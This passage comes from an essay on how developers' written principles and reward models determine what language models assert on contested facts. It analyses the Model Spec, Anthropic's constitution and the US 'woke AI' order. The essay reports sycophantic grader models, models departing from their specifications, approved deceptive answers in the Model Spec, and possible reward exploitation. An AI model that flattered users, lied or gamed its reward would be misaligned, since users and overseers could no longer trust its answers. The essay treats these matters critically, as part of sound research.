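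Their point about employment is a stronger reason to doubt that a diverse pool would help. Drawing on earlier research into data work, they argue that raters have an incentive to give the ratings they expect their mostly American or Western employers to want, even when those employers recruit worldwide. A rater in Manila may have no opinion about American minimum wages, but she knows that the company decides whether she gets more work. If she and a thousand others guess that the company prefers one conclusion, their ratings will lean toward it, however varied the pool looks. Companies seldom disclose who their raters are, so outsiders can't easily check.

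The same incentive could encourage accuracy if raters believed the company wanted it. Paying them to match fact-checkers would be a simple way to convince them, but Allen and colleagues avoided this because critics who consider fact-checkers biased could then say the same of the crowd. A developer could instead mix in invented studies whose correct reading nobody disputes, labelled so that the results please each side equally often, and pay raters for reading them correctly.

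## Do written principles set thresholds or dictate answers?

Raters have less need to guess which conclusion a company prefers if the company has told them in writing how to judge factual answers. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a model specification, a written statement of how their models should behave, and the US government has written rules for the language models it buys. A few of the rules in these documents dictate the answer. Several others set a threshold for factual claims, but they use words like "clear", so whoever applies the rule decides where the threshold lies.

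### How a rule reaches an answer

A developer might write that its model should say plainly what the evidence clearly supports. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company drafts such principles. Any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and staff from many departments approve the final version.

Training then has to turn the sentence into a reward. Human raters may read it in their instructions, or an AI grader in its prompt, and choose the answer that follows it better. Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which uses an AI grader, in 2022. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a list of principles, and an AI grader then used the principles to choose between pairs of answers. These choices train a reward model in the usual way, so the sentence affects the language model only through the graders'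 choices.

Developers can also train the model on the text itself. OpenAI uses a method it calls deliberative alignment, in which it teaches the model written policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. Anthropic has its model, Claude, use the constitution to write training material, including rankings of possible answers. Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read, whereas OpenAI says its own document is primarily for people.

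Training may not teach a model the rule as written. OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind the text, may accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, as in the food additive example, where always rejecting "it is safe" fitted every rating.

### Which clauses set a threshold

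A clause sets a threshold if it specifies how much support an assertion needs and lets the evidence determine the conclusion. It dictates an answer if it fixes the conclusion regardless of the evidence.

OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Objectivity remains a firm default, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers can ask for a particular slant, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

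The clauses quoted below, from the edition of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), are examples of how a developer writes rules about facts. Some may no longer apply, because OpenAI has revised the document at least three times since. A revision in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Anthropic's constitution for Claude dates from January 2026.

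| Document | What the clause asks of the model | Effect on a factual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution, January 2026 | Say plainly what the evidence clearly supports, even if some people dislike it | Sets a threshold |
| Model Spec, October 2025 | Avoid false neutrality where there is no valid opposing perspective | Sets a threshold |
| Model Spec, October 2025 | Keep the facts the same however the user phrases the question | Neither |
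| Model Spec, October 2025 | Never avoid a topic just because it is controversial | Neither |
| Model Spec, October 2025 | Answer as if it did not know certain dangerous or confidential information | Dictates the answer |

Anthropic's clause on clear evidence is an example of a threshold. The company wants Claude to give balanced information where reasonable people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. But it rules out false balance and asks Claude to be plain when the evidence is clear, as it is that the earth is round. If research clearly showed whether a rise in the minimum wage had reduced employment, Claude should report the finding, whichever way it went.

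The constitution doesn't say how probable a claim has to be before the evidence for it counts as clear, so two graders can use different thresholds and both sincerely say they are following it. By the threshold formula, a grader who requires a probability of 0.7 treats a false assertion as about 2.3 times as bad as a missed truth, while one who requires 0.95 treats it as 19 times as bad.

OpenAI's 2025 clause on false neutrality has the same gap. Under it, the model should answer directly where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", and may explain that a theory has no supporting evidence. One example, whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, is easy to answer without a rule. For minimum wages, whether the model should answer directly depends on what makes an opposing perspective valid, and a grader may more readily consider a perspective valid if she shares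 it.

The clauses about phrasing and controversial topics each rule out one improper influence, but neither specifies how much evidence is enough. A model could follow both and discuss minimum wages with every user, yet still give them all the conclusion its raters happened to like.

The clearest dictated answers come from the 2025 rules on secrets and weapons. In one example, a user trying to confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon describes mixing three chemicals in a certain order and asks whether the model knows of any application. The approved answer is that the model isn't aware of any, even though it is. In another example, OpenAI has confidentially told the model never to use the word "delve". The user asks whether it has recently seen the words "Never use the word", and demands a yes or no. The approved answer is "NO", which OpenAI labels a lie of commission.

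In both cases the model decides what to assert based on the harm the truth would do rather than on the evidence. OpenAI's reason is that if the model refused only when a guess was right, the refusal would confirm the guess. OpenAI also ranks refusing above lying and expects such questions to be extremely rare. The lie is at least described in a public document, so anyone can object to it, and neither example concerns party politics.

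Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also dictate answers. In the 2025 edition, a company may instruct the model to oppose affirmative action, and a user who asks for its view may never learn of the instruction. In another example, a company's bot may say it isn't sure whether it runs on GPT-4, even though it does. OpenAI describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, and promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT.

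### Contested politics

In an example of political even-handedness from the October 2026 revision, a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision that limits how far judges defer to government agencies. The approved answer describes what the decision does, then reports that supporters see it as a check on agency power and that critics fear it will weaken expert regulation. The rejected answer opens with the claim that the court's conservative majority has made it much harder for agencies to do their jobs.

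The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this example in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. His main criticism of the revision is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. This criticism applies to this example, which shows that a model should not slant its answer towards the user, but not what it should do when critics predict more lawsuits and the first two years of data show fewer. A model that has learned only to report both sides might repeat the prediction without mentioning the data.

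Other critics think the rules openly favour some viewpoints. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, in *OpenAI* (2025), called the February 2025 edition "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral" and cited its bans on praising violent extremism and demeaning protected groups. That seems true, but a ban on insults doesn't change how probable any factual claim is. The same post quotes an example in which a user asks for average SAT scores by students' ethnicity and parents' education. The model should look up the figures and give them, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. So OpenAI had ruled out fairness as a reason to withhold facts.

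### Deference to experts

A rule that a model should follow expert consensus is hard to classify. It seems to set a threshold, because experts change their minds when the evidence changes. But at any given moment it dictates the answer, so a user who supplies a good new study will get the same reply as before.

The classification depends on whether the model treats the consensus as evidence or as an order. Suppose expert panels endorse 95 per cent of true claims of a certain kind and 10 per cent of false ones. If a claim starts at even odds, an endorsement raises the odds to 9.5 to 1, or a probability of about 0.90. A user then supplies studies that the panel had not seen and that are 20 times as probable if the claim is false. The odds fall to 9.5 to 20, or a probability of about 0.32. If the threshold for asserting a claim is 0.8, a model that treats the consensus as evidence asserts the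 claim before it sees the studies but not afterwards, while a model that treats it as an order asserts the claim both times.

Anthropic chose the first approach. In its constitution, the company asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and reasoning, even where this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. A model that followed this well could have expressed doubt about the World Health Organization's statement in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne.

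The approach is risky because most challenges to an expert consensus are wrong, and a single new study is rarely strong enough to multiply the odds by 20. A model that overrates its own reading of the evidence would do better to defer to the experts. Anthropic's rule is better only for a model that can judge studies well, and Yang's experiment with invented patient records suggests that some current agents do not consistently do so when the subject is vaccines.

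### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two requirements for the large language models that federal agencies buy.

The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This sets a threshold, but one as vague as Anthropic's. It could require a model to say that minimum wages reduce employment, that they don't, or that nobody knows.

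The second requirement is ideological neutrality. Models must not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Read on its own, this requirement forbids values in the direct role, because a dogma that changes an answer is being used in place of evidence.

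But the order names only one side's dogmas, and it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI includes. Researchers study whether unconscious bias affects hiring, and their findings could go either way. The order's wording allows two readings. The rule sets a threshold if an official asks only whether the model's answer fits those findings, but it dictates a conclusion if the official treats any answer that affirms the concept as dogma.

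Supporters can point to the failures that the order itself describes. One image generator had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders, which was plainly inaccurate. The order also complains of a model that said a user should not misgender somebody even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. That is a moral judgement rather than a factual error. (OpenAI's October 2025 Spec contains almost the same question, and the approved answer is that misgendering one person to stop a nuclear war would be acceptable.)

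The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in August 2025 that the order would push companies to censor their models and abandon work on reducing bias, which could make the models less accurate. The order's text doesn't require this, but a company that wants government contracts may avoid answers that an official could object to, regardless of the evidence for them.

In guidance issued on 11 December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put both requirements into their contracts and to ask sellers for documents, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses, and for a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Under the order, a company can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing its model's specification, hidden instructions or test results, and agencies should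 avoid demanding the model's parameters where they can. Much therefore depends on what companies write about their own models. The requirements apply only to models sold to the government, although a company may not want to maintain a separate model for one customer.

### Do graders and models follow the rules?

Human raters given the same instructions often disagree. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other on about 73 per cent of comparisons. They were judging overall quality rather than applying a single rule, so some of the disagreement was about which qualities mattered most.

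AI graders tend to be more consistent than human graders, as they were in Anthropic's audit of political even-handedness. But consistency is a weak reason to prefer them if they learned the same convictions from similar data.

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a rule can leave a grader's own tendencies in place. The researchers had three open models rank possible answers using Anthropic's constitution, which discourages sycophancy, and estimated how much each model's rankings rewarded sycophancy. Gemma 3 rewarded it, Qwen3 was close to neutral, and GPT-OSS penalised it.

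The three models were given the same constitution, but each also scored the answers for sycophancy, so the difference may partly reflect what each model classified as sycophantic. Either way, a developer who used Gemma as a grader and checked only the constitution's text would have believed that the training discouraged flattery.

Trained models also depart from their specifications. *SpecEval* (2025) turned the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts and used AI judges to score the answers of 16 models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the rules 79 per cent of the time on average, but did worse on rules about avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions. This is probably easier, because a model can offer several opinions without judging which of them the evidence supports.

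The study also compared a developer's rules, its model's answers, and the verdicts of the developer's own judge model on those answers, all of which should agree. If they conflict, the model may have broken a rule, or the judge may have interpreted the rule differently from the people who wrote it. A score such as 79 per cent therefore depends on both the model's compliance and the judge's interpretation.

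GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer models follow the Model Spec better than older ones, according to OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI released these tests in March 2026 and designed them to cover as much of the Spec as possible. It attributes a small part of the improvement to judging old models by rules written after their release. CNA reports that when OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, it again said that its current models do not fully reflect the text. None of these results measures how much evidence a model requires before it asserts a politically contested claim.

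### Rewards with visible weights

Gaebler and colleagues noticed Gemma's reward for sycophancy because they had broken the reward into named parts. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution into a rubric of 329 items, each describing one behaviour with a scale and scoring guidance. One item covers overstating certainty. Overly harsh and overly soft feedback are separate items, so a higher score always means more of the behaviour described.

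Their experiments used 89 of the items. An AI judge gives an answer a score $s_i$ on each item, and the reward is the weighted sum

$$R = \sum_i w_i s_i.$$

The researchers chose the weights $w_i$ that best predicted each model's rankings of possible answers. They could then change a weight by hand, pick the answer with the highest reward under the new weights for each prompt, and train the model to imitate those answers.

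Increasing the penalty for sycophancy made the trained models much less sensitive to users' opinions. In the test, a model rated the same text on a five-point scale twice, once after the user had said they liked it and once after the user had said they disliked it. The gap between the two ratings shrank for all three models, including on written arguments, a type of text not in the training data. It did not disappear, partly because the judge's scores contain errors.

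The political experiment used 2,000 questions on 25 American topics. The rubric scores liberal and conservative argument separately, so an answer that develops both sides gets different scores from one that develops neither. The researchers raised the weight on conservative argument by $\beta\sigma/2$ and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the original rewards and $\beta$ is a number they chose. An answer that scored one point higher on conservative argument and one point lower on liberal argument therefore gained $\beta\sigma$ in reward. As $\beta$ rose, all three models moved to the right, even on topics left out of the training. The range of positions was about as wide as the range among the existing models the researchers tested.

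This adjustment works like the bonus that the sympathetic rater gives to a conclusion she likes. It rewards one side's arguments regardless of the evidence, so a developer who used it on factual questions would be dictating answers. Unlike the rater's bonus, which is invisible in her ratings, the adjustment appears in a list of weights, where someone can read it, object to it, and set it to zero.

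Leaving an item out of the rubric can be as useful as including one. In another experiment, the researchers altered preference labels so that they increasingly favoured stereotyped job recommendations for men and women. Models trained with ordinary reward models learned the stereotypes and applied them to film recommendations too. Models trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric could capture whether a model treated men and women differently, but not which jobs it recommended to each, so the reward could not easily encode the stereotype.

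A developer could try the same with politics by removing every item that records which party an answer pleases. Raters' convictions would then affect the reward in fewer ways, but they might still affect it through a related item. For example, if answers that please one party contained more caveats, the weight on caveats would partly reflect those convictions. An AI judge could also grade accuracy more leniently for claims it is biased toward, and no choice of weights would correct that.

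The researchers acknowledge that they can't directly control behaviours missing from the rubric, and that training harder for a high reward might lead the model to exploit mistakes in the scoring. They found that general knowledge stayed broadly stable, but they didn't check the accuracy of the political answers. The study therefore shows that a developer can see and change what it rewards, but not that the resulting model follows the evidence on disputed facts.

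Their way of scoring sycophancy could help with that. The judge compares the model's answer with new answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion. A judge could similarly score whether a claim changes when the studies in the prompt change, which would give responsiveness to evidence its own weight.

### What writing the threshold down can change

The main advantage of a written rule is that people outside the company can dispute it. They can object that Anthropic should not let Claude contradict health authorities, or that OpenAI should not approve a lie about chemicals, whereas they have no way to dispute the thresholds of 40 anonymous contractors. OpenAI says its own staff can often reach real agreement once they have written down a tradeoff precisely enough to make the disagreement concrete. It concedes that "be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure".

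A vague rule loses much of this advantage. Suppose the evidence supports two mirrored claims equally, at 0.85, and a grader must decide whether each is "clear". She may approve the claim she likes by requiring only 0.7, and reject the one she doesn't by requiring 0.95. Her convictions decided the ratings, but they will look like policy to anyone who checks her work, because she applied the written rule both times.

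If a threshold of 0.8 were written down and her probabilities were recorded, other people could see the inconsistency. She could hide it by reporting less than 0.8 for the claim she dislikes, but they could then compare that figure with the studies. Neither company publishes such a threshold. A developer would need several, because errors do more harm on some subjects than on others, and each would invite an argument about which mistakes are worse.

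Those arguments would be about values in the indirect role, where Douglas thinks they belong. But a government that buys models could demand a low threshold for claims it likes and a high one for claims it doesn't, much as an official could use the neutrality requirement now. Publishing the thresholds would at least let readers compare them.
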